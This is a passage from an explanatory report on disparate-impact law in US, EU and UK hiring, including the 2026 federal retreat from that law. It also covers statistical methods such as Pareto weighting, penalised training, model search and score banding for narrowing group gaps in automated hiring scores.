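The *Uniform Guidelines* treat any selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. An employer can do this by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a characteristic important for the job. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for the first kind of study, 19 for the second and 25 for the third.

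Despite their detail, the guidelines don't bind courts. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Courts have still often followed the guidelines, starting with earlier versions in the 1970s.

A specification that follows the four-fifths rule by requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.8 may reduce the risk of a claim, but it isn't a safe harbour. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about police drug tests on hair samples, roughly 1.3% of Black officers' tests and 0.3% of White officers' tests came back positive, so the impact ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99. A federal appeals court still found enough evidence of disparate impact to require the city to justify the test, because the difference was highly unlikely to be due to chance.

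### The ban on adjusting scores

The 1991 Act also contains the ban that ended the US Employment Service's ranking within ethnic groups. An employer may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the separate cutoffs in the worked example and Darlington's bonus *k*, however small, when the groups are defined by race or sex. The ban doesn't mention age or disability, which other statutes cover.

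It isn't settled whether every résumé score counts as a "test". This probably matters little in practice, because adding points for an applicant's race would be ordinary disparate treatment even if the score isn't a test.

A developer can't justify using group membership in a model by showing that it improves accuracy. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that the employer had to treat each woman as an individual, even though the average was correct. A hiring model with sex as an input would have the same defect. The counterfactual approach to fairness, which sometimes includes race in a model to remove a misleading association, therefore faces a serious legal obstacle in US hiring.

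*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an employer that tried to undo a racial disparity in test results. New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of White, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had expected promotion sued.

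In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of promotion exams. It held that the city had acted because of race, which it could do only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. An impact ratio well below 0.8 wasn't enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

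The Court also discussed two milder remedies the city could have used, which were reducing the weight of the written exam from 60% to 30% and grouping similar scores into bands treated as equal. The Court said that making either change after seeing the results, in order to help minority candidates, could violate the ban on altering scores by race. But it added that Title VII lets employers consider, before they use a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

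### Which design choices are lawful

The table applies these rules to the main choices in a specification. "Barred" and "accepted" describe the usual result, because unusual evidence can change the outcome of a case.

| Design choice | Position under Title VII | Main legal argument |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff or extra points for one race or sex | Barred | Congress banned this explicitly in 1991 |
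| Ranking people within their own group, or reserving places by race or sex | Barred | A person's result depends on their group |
| Race or sex as an input to the score | Almost certainly barred | Applicants with identical answers get different scores |
| Discarding or regrouping results because of the racial gap | Barred without strong evidence of liability | *Ricci* |
| Sex or race as a factor under an affirmative action plan | Disputed | Older Supreme Court decisions allow some plans, but the government doubts they survive |
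| One formula for everybody, with weights chosen partly to raise the impact ratio | Disputed | Equal treatment in use, but a group-conscious motive |
| Training with group data to reduce gaps, then scoring without it | Disputed | Same argument about motive |
| Choosing the less harmful of two equally effective tests before using either | Generally accepted | The Act's third step asks employers to do this |
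| Removing inputs irrelevant to the job, or advertising more widely | Generally accepted | Everyone faces the same rule, and the change has a job-related reason |
| Recording selection rates by group | Generally accepted | Federal recordkeeping rules require it |

The leading case on affirmative action plans is *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county agency promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to count Joyce's sex as one factor under a temporary plan to correct that imbalance. Lower courts still have to follow the decision, but an employer that relied on it in 2026 would take a considerable risk.

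The most important dispute for software developers is whether the law allows a uniform formula chosen with group outcomes in mind. The closest precedent is probably *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). After more than 25,000 people took a police exam with 25 sections, its designers chose nine sections to score, to reduce adverse impact while keeping adequate validity. They scored everyone by the same formula. A federal appeals court held that wanting to reduce adverse impact was not the same as intending to discriminate against White applicants.

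*Hayden* came ten years before *Ricci*, in which the Supreme Court overturned a decision that had relied on *Hayden*. The Office of Legal Counsel now takes the opposite view, arguing that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On this view, choosing the weight of an ability test partly based on its effect on the impact ratio could be illegal, even though every applicant faces the same formula.

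That argument is hard to apply consistently. The Act's third step involves finding an alternative with less impact, which requires comparing the alternatives' results by group. The Office accepts the third step, so its view should leave some room for choosing between equally effective models. A rule such as "among models with the same validity, use the one with the highest impact ratio" is therefore easier to defend legally than a rule that gives up some validity for a better ratio. Title VII doesn't require the second rule, and whether the law permits it may depend on how a court interprets the employer's motive.

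Timing is also less clear for software than for a firefighters' exam. New Haven held one exam and then threw out the results, but a vendor may retrain its model every few months on the results of the last version. Changing the scores of people who have already applied looks like *Ricci*, while changing the model only for future applicants looks more like designing a new test. An employer that wants to reduce gaps should do so before the model scores anyone and write down the job-related reasons for its choice.

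### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which states a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) notes that the order also directs the EEOC and other agencies to give enforcement of such claims low priority. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. Neither step repealed the 1991 Act, and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

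The Office of Legal Counsel later gave the legal reasoning in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued on 9 June at the EEOC's request. The Office concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional.

The Office argues that an employer can rarely be sure it is safe from a lawsuit, because nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. To avoid being sued, the employer may check the racial results of its practices and change those practices until the numbers look acceptable, which the Office considers a decision based on race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office argues that it also forbids the government to pressure private employers into doing so. It notes that the Supreme Court left this question open in *Ricci* and warned in a 2015 housing case that liability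 based on statistics alone could lead to quotas.

The Office doesn't conclude that courts should strike down the 1991 provisions. It proposes to save them by treating disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, much as the Supreme Court did with the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). This requires three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, diploma requirements and background checks are presumptively job related.
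- The applicant must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The applicant must prove that an alternative would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The first limit would make the most difference for a screening system. Under the *Uniform Guidelines*, a vendor whose model has adverse impact needs a validation study. Under the Office's reading, the vendor would usually need to show only a plausible connection between the model's inputs and the job. The second limit could also help the vendor if the gap in scores reflected differences in earlier schooling, although the Office doesn't discuss software.

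Law professors Pauline Kim (Washington University in St. Louis) and Olatunde Johnson (Columbia) reply in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office misdescribes how applicants prove a case, misreads the text and purpose of Title VII, and sees a conflict with the Constitution where none exists.

Their first objection is that Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality, and the three steps support this. A gap alone only requires the employer to explain its practice. The employer can keep a job-related test, however large the gap, unless it refuses an equally good alternative. The Office calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified" proportionality mandate, but these two limits are large qualifications.

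Kim and Johnson also say that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded test results because of race. But the Supreme Court found that the city had no strong reason to expect liability if it kept them. The Office replies that this proves its point, since the city gave in to the pressure anyway. One case shows that the incentive exists, but not how often employers act on it or that they couldn't respond by validating their tests.

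Kim and Johnson stress that Congress expressly wrote the disparate-impact standard into the statute, and that the Supreme Court has applied and upheld it for decades. The burden of proof seems the hardest part of the text for the Office to explain. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is. Two of the requirements that the Office presumes to be job related, aptitude tests and high-school diplomas, are the kinds that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*.

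The Office points out that Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so there was a serious risk that it meant to discriminate. That makes the result compatible with the Office's theory, but the Court instead reasoned that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

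Kim and Johnson argue that both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment gave Congress the power to pass such a law, and that courts need not give the Office's opinions special weight. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) adds that the Office's version would make it easier for employers to exclude capable workers. Kim and Johnson appear to interpret the existing statute and precedents better, but the Office may better anticipate how the present Supreme Court will rule, given how *Callais* changed a similar law.

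For now, the opinion has limited effect outside the government. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. The opinion also excludes age discrimination, which doesn't raise the same constitutional problem. State laws, including those of California and New Jersey, recognise disparate impact separately.

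### Guidelines, workforce reports and the Supreme Court

Federal agencies have since acted on the opinion. In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the *Uniform Guidelines* from its hiring regulations. The EEOC also rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines that month.

The proposal that the EEOC sent to the White House in October appears to concern the *Uniform Guidelines*. The EEOC's July agenda, covered in National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), includes an item to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines, and Law360's description of the proposal matches that item. The agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. White House review comes before final publication, so sending the proposal there didn't withdraw anything. Rescission by the EEOC also wouldn't decide whether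 the other agencies keep using the guidelines.

Employers still have to keep records on applicants. In June 2026, the White House budget office approved the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements for another three years, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. An employer or a court could use these records to calculate a screening system's impact ratio.

The EEO-1 reports are separate and describe a company's existing workforce. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 employees, and some smaller federal contractors, have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in ten broad job categories. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. It argued that the data were unnecessary and burdensome and might encourage discrimination, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*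 (Greene, 2026). The Federal Register (2026) notice scheduled a public hearing for 11 August and set a 24 August deadline for comments.

The commission made the change final on 8 December, again by a 2–1 vote, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said some companies had used the data to justify hiring by race or sex, and that the EEOC could still subpoena data in an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said discrimination would become harder to prove. The reports never included how many applicants a screening system rejected, so losing them mainly affects decisions about which employers to investigate.

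The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October to decide whether a group claiming that a race-neutral policy targets it must show disproportionate harm, or disparate impact, to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The Association for Education Fairness, a group of parents, is suing over admissions to selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Students qualify for a lottery through standardised test scores, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still made up a larger share of those offered places than of applicants.

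This is a constitutional case about public schools, so it can't directly decide what Title VII's disparate-impact provisions mean. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says that it could still affect employment law. If the parents win, White or Asian applicants might find it easier to challenge a scoring formula that an employer chose to help other groups, even if their own group still passed at the highest rate. That would make the disputed choices in the table riskier.

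### Who is liable when a vendor supplies the score

An employer is responsible for its selection practices even if it bought the software from a vendor. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether the vendor is responsible too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

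Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed because Title VII and similar laws also cover an employer's agents. The complaint alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

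In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for age discrimination. People aged 40 or over can join if they applied through Workday since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday had told the court that its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. Preliminary certification doesn't establish that the software discriminated, and Workday can later ask the judge to break up the group.

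Unlike race and sex claims, age claims aren't covered by the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, but employers can defend against them more easily because they can rely on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring age claims based on disparate impact. Those rulings don't bind the court in California.

Two applicants sued Eightfold AI in a California state court in January 2026, alleging that the company compiled information about job seekers and scored them from 0 to 5 for employers. They argue that the results are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks. If so, applicants would be entitled to notice, a copy of the report before an employer rejects them because of it, and a chance to correct mistakes. The suit doesn't depend on any difference between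 groups. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data provided by candidates and its customers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of hiring scores in a 2024 circular, but withdrew the circular in 2025. A win for the applicants would make it easier to find out why a system rejected someone, but it wouldn't require the score to be valid or the impact ratio to be high.

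### Indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. European law has no fixed ratio like the US four-fifths rule for judging that disadvantage. The UK's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test, and tribunals weigh the employer's need against the harm to the group. This weighing gives applicants more room than US law does to argue that an employer should accept slightly lower validity in exchange for a much smaller gap in outcomes.

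Applicants also don't have to explain why a test disadvantages them. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the pass rate for ethnic-minority candidates on a test required for promotion was about 40% of the rate for White candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates could still bring a claim, though the employer could try to justify the test. The same reasoning would help someone challenging a model that nobody can fully explain.

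EU and UK law both allow positive action, meaning measures to help under-represented groups, but restrict it when employers choose between candidates. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed public employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if they also consider each candidate's circumstances. It rejected a Swedish rule that gave preference to less-qualified candidates. In the UK, an employer may favour someone from an under-represented group only if that person is as qualified as the other candidate, and it can't do so as a general policy.

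Applicants who pass the same assessment aren't necessarily equally qualified. Cheshire Police treated 127 applicants who passed its interview as equally qualified, then used positive action to choose among them. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that they weren't equally qualified and that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a White heterosexual man who had done well at the interview.

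## Building the chosen trade-off into a scoring model

An employer that must score everyone by the same formula has to change that formula to narrow the gap between groups. Its developers can reweight or delete inputs, penalise the gap during training, choose among many finished models, or treat close scores as ties. These methods can use data on race, sex and age to build the model without using them to score applicants.

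### Weighting a few test scores

*Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs Between Selection Quality and Adverse Impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) describes a method for choosing the weights in a weighted sum of tests. The method finds the Pareto-optimal weightings, where neither selection quality nor adverse impact can be improved without worsening the other, and calculates the relative importance each weighting gives to these two goals. The employer supplies each test's validity and group difference and the correlations between tests, from its own study or from published averages.

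A simple way to express that importance is to choose the weights that maximise

*r* − *v* × *d*,

where *v* is the amount of validity the employer would give up to reduce the group difference by one standard deviation. The table applies this to the interview and ability test from the earlier examples, with validities of 0.42 and 0.31, group differences of 0.23 and 0.79, and a correlation of 0.2 between them. The impact ratio again assumes a cutoff that passes 20% of the higher-scoring group.

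| *v* | Weight on ability test (interview = 1) | Validity (*r*) | Group difference (*d*) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.479 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.466 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.440 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.395 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Plotted with *d* on the horizontal axis and *r* on the vertical axis, these points form a curve that rises steeply from the lower left and flattens towards the upper right. An employer that starts from the best prediction can therefore reduce *d* at first with little loss of validity. Moving from the top row to the next reduces *d* by 0.14 and validity by 0.013. Moving from the fourth row to the last reduces *d* by only 0.08 and validity by 0.025. Equal weights, the poor compromise described earlier, give a point below this curve.

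Employers can use statistics to draw this curve, but they have to choose *v* themselves. Two employers who agree on every number in the table could still choose different values. Of 1,000 Black applicants, an employer with a *v* of 0 passes about 79, and one with a *v* of 0.30 passes about 142.

The method can fail, as in the last row, where reaching a ratio of 0.8 requires giving the ability test a negative weight. Of two applicants with the same interview score, the one who answers more test questions correctly then ranks lower. An employer can forbid negative weights, but then these two measures can't reach 0.8 at this cutoff. Campion warns of a milder version of the problem, in which the least valid test gets the most weight. Either result suggests that the employer wants a smaller gap than its tests can produce without losing too much predictive validity.

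*Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (2020) gives practical advice on Pareto weighting and suggests defences against legal challenges. It predates the US government's recent argument that choosing a neutral formula because of its racial results is intentional discrimination.

### Deleting inputs or penalising the gap

Text gives a model thousands of inputs, too many to weight by hand, and some of them mainly indicate the speaker's demographic group. For example, if supervisors rate men lower than women, the phrase "my husband" can raise a score simply because women say it more often.

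Rottman and colleagues, who all worked at HireVue, compared two automated remedies using recorded video interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. Human raters had evaluated the interviews during hiring. The researchers trained models on the transcripts to predict a one-question rating of teaching quality, which was available for the 13,518 applicants the organisation hired. The models' 16,285 inputs recorded the words each applicant used and their meaning in context. The researchers set aside 30% of the applicants for testing.

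Their first remedy, iterative predictor removal, deletes inputs in rounds:

1. Train the model, then measure the gap between the highest-scoring group and every other group by race, sex and age.
2. For each input, divide its contribution to each gap by its contribution to the model's predictions.
3. Add up these ratios for each input, counting the larger gaps more heavily.
4. Delete the 100 inputs with the highest totals, retrain the model and start again.

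In a linear model like this one, Step 2 does not protect useful inputs as intended. An input's contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages, and its contribution to prediction is the size of its weight times its standard deviation. Dividing the first by the second cancels the size of the weight, leaving only the standardised group difference and a sign for whether the input widens or narrows the gap. A highly predictive word and a nearly useless one therefore rank equally if the groups differ equally in how often they use them.

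The other remedy, multipenalty optimisation, keeps every input and changes the training objective. The model's weights minimise

Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + *α* × Σ*w*² + *β* × Σ(*m*ₖ − *m*)²,

where *y* is the actual rating, *ŷ* is the predicted rating and *w* is the weight on an input. The first term measures prediction error. The second discourages large weights, which tend to fit accidents in the training data, and these two terms together make an ordinary ridge regression. The third term adds a cost for every group *k* whose average prediction *m*ₖ differs from the overall average *m*. With a *β* of 0, gaps cost nothing, and a higher *β* makes the model accept more prediction error to reduce them.

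The table shows results for the test applicants. The impact ratios are calculated from *d*, not taken from the study, assuming that scores are normally distributed and the cutoff passes 20% of White applicants.

| Penalty weight (*β*) | Validity (*r*) | Black–White *d* | *d* between under-40s and older applicants | Black–White impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
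| 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The curve has the same shape as in the two-test example. Raising *β* from 0 to 0.3 lowers validity by 0.013 and reduces the Black–White *d* by 0.205. Raising it from 3 to 10 lowers validity by another 0.013 but reduces *d* by only 0.057. An employer that wants a ratio of 0.8 at this cutoff needs a *β* of about 3, which lowers the expected performance of the top 20% of applicants by about 0.08 standard deviations.

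Deleting inputs did worse than the penalty. Deleting 3,000 inputs also brought the Black–White *d* to about 0.13, but validity fell to 0.443, compared with 0.501 under the penalty. After 4,000 deletions, women's small lead over men had become a small lead for men. Deletion forces a weight to zero, while the penalty can reduce it by any amount. The signs of trouble are validity that keeps falling while the gap barely changes, and a new gap in the opposite direction.

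The penalty can also make individual weights hard to defend. One input had a weight of −0.67 on the paper's scale in the ordinary model, 0.76 at a *β* of 0.3, and 2.51 at a *β* of 10. The penalized model added points for something the ordinary model had subtracted points for, because doing so narrowed the gaps. Developers should list the inputs whose weights change sign and check whether anyone can explain the changes in terms of the job.

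These results come from a vendor's study of one job at one organisation. The researchers had no self-reported data on race, sex or age, so they used software to infer them from applicants' names and video thumbnails. They think the resulting errors made both the original gaps and the improvements look smaller than they were.

Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty method more broadly in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*. In simulations, it often matched the validity of traditional scoring, with consistently less risk of adverse impact. It did about as well as Pareto weighting, and had an advantage when the weights for individual test questions were set using data from fewer than 150 people. Pareto weighting also became slow to compute with many inputs. In six real assessment settings, the penalty method again had similar validity to the alternatives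 and a lower risk of adverse impact.

The effect of a given *β* depends on the data and on the scale of the ratings, so an employer that specifies only "*β* = 3" may get a different trade-off when the vendor retrains the model. The employer should also record how much validity it is willing to lose and the impact ratio it expects, so that someone can adjust *β* to match.

### The bonus inside the penalty

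Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, worked out what a model must reward to meet a minimum impact ratio. They proved that the best it can do, with plenty of data and a flexible enough form, is to rank applicants by

E(performance given inputs) + *λ* × P(applicant belongs to the minority group given inputs).

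If the ordinary model already meets the minimum, *λ* is 0. Otherwise, *λ* must be large enough to raise the ratio to that minimum.

This is close to Darlington's 1971 formula, which gave every minority applicant the same advantage, *k*. Here every applicant gets a bonus of *λ* times the probability, estimated from their other answers, that they belong to the minority group. The model has no input for race, but its scores depend on an estimate of race. Opponents of training with group data could cite this in the legal dispute over such models.

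The estimate is often wrong about individuals. Suppose *λ* is 0.5. A Black applicant has a predicted performance of 0.60 and answers that suggest only a 20% chance of being Black, for a total of 0.70. A White applicant has a predicted performance of 0.45 and answers that suggest a 60% chance, for a total of 0.75. The White applicant now ranks higher because of a rule meant to help Black applicants. Strong minority applicants are especially likely to lose out this way if high scores are more common in the majority group.

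Zhang and colleagues simulated models that used five standard methods, including ability tests and structured interviews, to select 30% of applicants. Raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced validity from 0.48 to 0.37. At required ratios of 0.7 and above, the constrained model rejected more than 20% of the minority applicants whom the unconstrained model would have selected. An employer can count these rejections by running both models on the same applicants.

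That loss of validity is larger than in the HireVue study, probably because thousands of language inputs offer more ways to reach similar predictions than five test scores do.

Zhang and colleagues also found predictive bias in about 90% of their 4,320 simulation runs. Their proof concerns flexible, nonlinear models, but Rottman and colleagues saw the same pattern in a linear model. Black teachers' ratings were on average 0.44 standard deviations below White teachers'. The ordinary model over-predicted Black teachers' ratings by 0.13 standard deviations relative to White teachers'. With a *β* of 100, the penalised model predicted almost no gap between the groups, so the relative over-prediction rose to 0.42.

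Whether that is a failure depends on the ratings. If the 0.44 gap reflects real differences in teaching, the penalised model is less accurate about both groups. If biased supervisors produced the gap, the penalty may bring the scores closer to actual teaching quality. An employer could therefore choose a high *β* because it distrusts the ratings, or because it trusts them and wants more equal outcomes anyway. It should record its reason in the specification, because evidence that the ratings are accurate would undermine only the first reason.

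Developers can also change the training data instead of the objective. The oversampling study in the same article used data from 2,501 applicants for service jobs to predict the employer's own screening decisions. The researchers added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or artificial records resembling them, until all groups had the same pass rate in the training data. In the most accurate type of model, this raised the Black–White impact ratio from 0.715 to 0.747 and the Hispanic–White ratio from 0.611 to 0.649, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. The model still learned from applicants' answers, which still differed between groups.

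Zhang and colleagues conclude that machine learning may bring incremental improvements but is unlikely to resolve adverse impact. Campion cites their article and the HireVue study as evidence that such algorithms reduce adverse impact only slightly and also slightly reduce validity. This summary describes the oversampling results well but understates a fall in *d* from 0.62 to 0.05.

### Gains that shrink in the next sample

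A developer who picks the weights that look best in one data set will partly be selecting for chance errors in that data. Suppose two equally valid tests both have a true *d* of 0.5, and an employer estimates their group differences from 80 White and 20 Black applicants. Each estimate will typically be off by about 0.25. If the errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates will average about 0.36. An employer that chooses the test with the lower estimate will expect an impact ratio of about 0.57 at the 20% cutoff but get 0.45. With 400 White and 100 Black applicants, it will expect about 0.50 and still get 0.45.

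Earlier work had found that Pareto weights could more than double the number of job offers to minority applicants, compared with equal weights. In *Diversity Shrinkage* (2017), Song, Wee and Newman simulated samples of different sizes, derived Pareto weights from each and applied those weights to new data.

Shrinkage depended on the tests as well as the sample size. When the employer combined ability tests with other measures, such as personality questionnaires, shrinkage was sizable in samples of 500 or fewer people. When it combined only the parts of an ability test, shrinkage was usually negligible with at least 100 people. The larger the predicted gain, the more it shrank. But with at least 100 people, Pareto weights usually still beat equal weights in new data.

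The clearest sign of shrinkage is a much wider gap among held-out applicants than in the training data. The HireVue results already allow for this because they come from held-out applicants. An employer too small to set people aside can estimate the loss in advance with the formula in *Adverse Impact Reduction and Job Performance Optimization via Pareto-Optimal Weighting* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2023). The accompanying code, *Pareto-Optimal Shrinkage Formula*, takes the sample size, the proposed weights and the tests' correlations with performance and race. Neither approach can account for a change in who applies.

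### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Retraining a model with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order in which it processes the data, can produce a model that is equally accurate overall but rejects different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that equally accurate models with different levels of disparate impact almost always exist. It concludes that companies should have to search for less discriminatory ones before using an algorithm in employment, housing or credit.

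The usual method is to set a minimum validity, train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups among those that meet the minimum. This needs no penalty weight, but the minimum similarly limits how much validity can be given up for a smaller gap. If the best model has a validity of 0.50, a minimum of 0.50 allows no loss, and a minimum of 0.47 allows a loss of up to 0.03.

The employer also has to decide when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, continue only while

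*b* × expected reduction in the gap > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of training one more model and *b* is the value the company puts on each unit of reduction. If a model costs $200 to train and the employer values each percentage point at $10,000, it should stop once another model would be expected to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. The company can't know the expected reduction exactly, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability. A company could show this calculation to a court as evidence of a reasonable search.

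In tests on credit and housing data, after about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were already tiny before the tenth. The tests didn't include hiring data. If hiring models behave similarly, an employer has little excuse for not searching at all, but it can't expect to solve the problem by searching through a thousand models.

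A search for a fairer model can find one that looks better only on the data used in the search. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that selects every past applicant known to have succeeded and every new applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in selection rates between groups on the new data, but it is useless for choosing among applicants. Less obvious versions of this problem arise whenever developers compare many models on the same data until one looks good. The usual sign is an improvement that disappears when the model is tested on applicants who were not part of the search.

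Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of performance can be computationally intractable in general, but they argue formally that this difficulty is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice. In their experiments, random retraining sometimes reduced the gap on new data without reducing performance.

Even after a successful search, an applicant's result can depend on which of the qualifying models the employer picks. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes a hypothetical Ontario employer whose developers build two hiring models with the same performance and the same fairness between groups. A minority applicant passes under one and fails under the other. The employer has no performance-related reason to prefer the model that rejects this person. Developers can measure the problem by counting the applicants who get different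 results from different qualifying models.

Pymetrics, the game-based screening vendor, argues that the diversity–validity dilemma is largely a product of older methods. It says psychologists overestimated the validity of traditional tests, relied on narrow theories of ability and optimised only for prediction. Software, it argues, can build hundreds of versions of an assessment and find one that both predicts well and meets the four-fifths rule. The company used only models that passed both checks, and took their existence to refute the dilemma.

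The company was right that researchers had overestimated the validity of ability tests and that optimising for one goal neglects the other. In use, its models also kept average impact ratios well above 0.8. But the fact that the models pass two thresholds doesn't show that the fairness requirement left accuracy intact. To show that, the company would have to compare each model with the most accurate one it could have built for the same job without the requirement. A fairness requirement can't raise the highest accuracy available, and in the studies by Rottman and Zhang, stricter requirements lowered it.

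The accuracy check was also weaker than a test of job performance. It measured how well a model could distinguish an employer's successful staff from a general comparison group when only some of those staff were in its training data. The company acknowledged that later research should test whether its models predict future performance.

Campion's review is more cautious. Besides the loss of validity, it warns that weights chosen to reduce gaps may be unstable from one sample to the next, and that all such methods create some predictive bias. Professional practice treats the absence of predictive bias as a central test of fairness. Pymetrics objects that this test assumes supervisors' ratings are accurate, which is correct but doesn't show that any particular employer's ratings are biased. On the present evidence, a search is worth doing because it sometimes finds a way to reduce gaps without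 losing validity, but an employer should expect any further reduction to lower validity.

### Treating close scores as ties

Score banding changes how the employer uses the scores and leaves the model alone. The employer groups scores into ranges and treats everyone within a range as equal. One traditional rule sets the width of a band at

1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)),

on the grounds that smaller differences could be measurement error. For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the band is about 12 points wide, so scores of 90 and 79 count as a tie. The employer then chooses within the band at random or by another measure, such as an interview. Breaking ties by race or sex would bring back the legal problem that a common formula avoids.

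Random choice within a wide band raises the impact ratio but sharply lowers expected performance. Suppose *d* is 0.7 and the employer wants to pass 20% of the higher-scoring group. Passing the top scorers gives a ratio of 0.31. If the employer instead treats everyone above that group's average as tied and passes a random 40% of them, the ratio rises to 0.48. But the average score of those who pass from the higher-scoring group falls from 1.40 to 0.80 standard deviations above that group's mean. With a validity of 0.42, their expected performance falls from 0.59 to 0.34.

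In the two-test example, changing the weights raised the ratio more than random choice within bands did and reduced predictive validity much less, because random choice discards useful information that reweighting keeps. Rottman and colleagues note that banding is more controversial than simple cutoffs. Two people one point apart can still fall in different bands, even though bands are used because one point means little. Bands are too wide if the tie-breaker decides most selections, because the tie-breaker is then the main selection method and needs its own evidence of validity.

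### Adding information with smaller group differences

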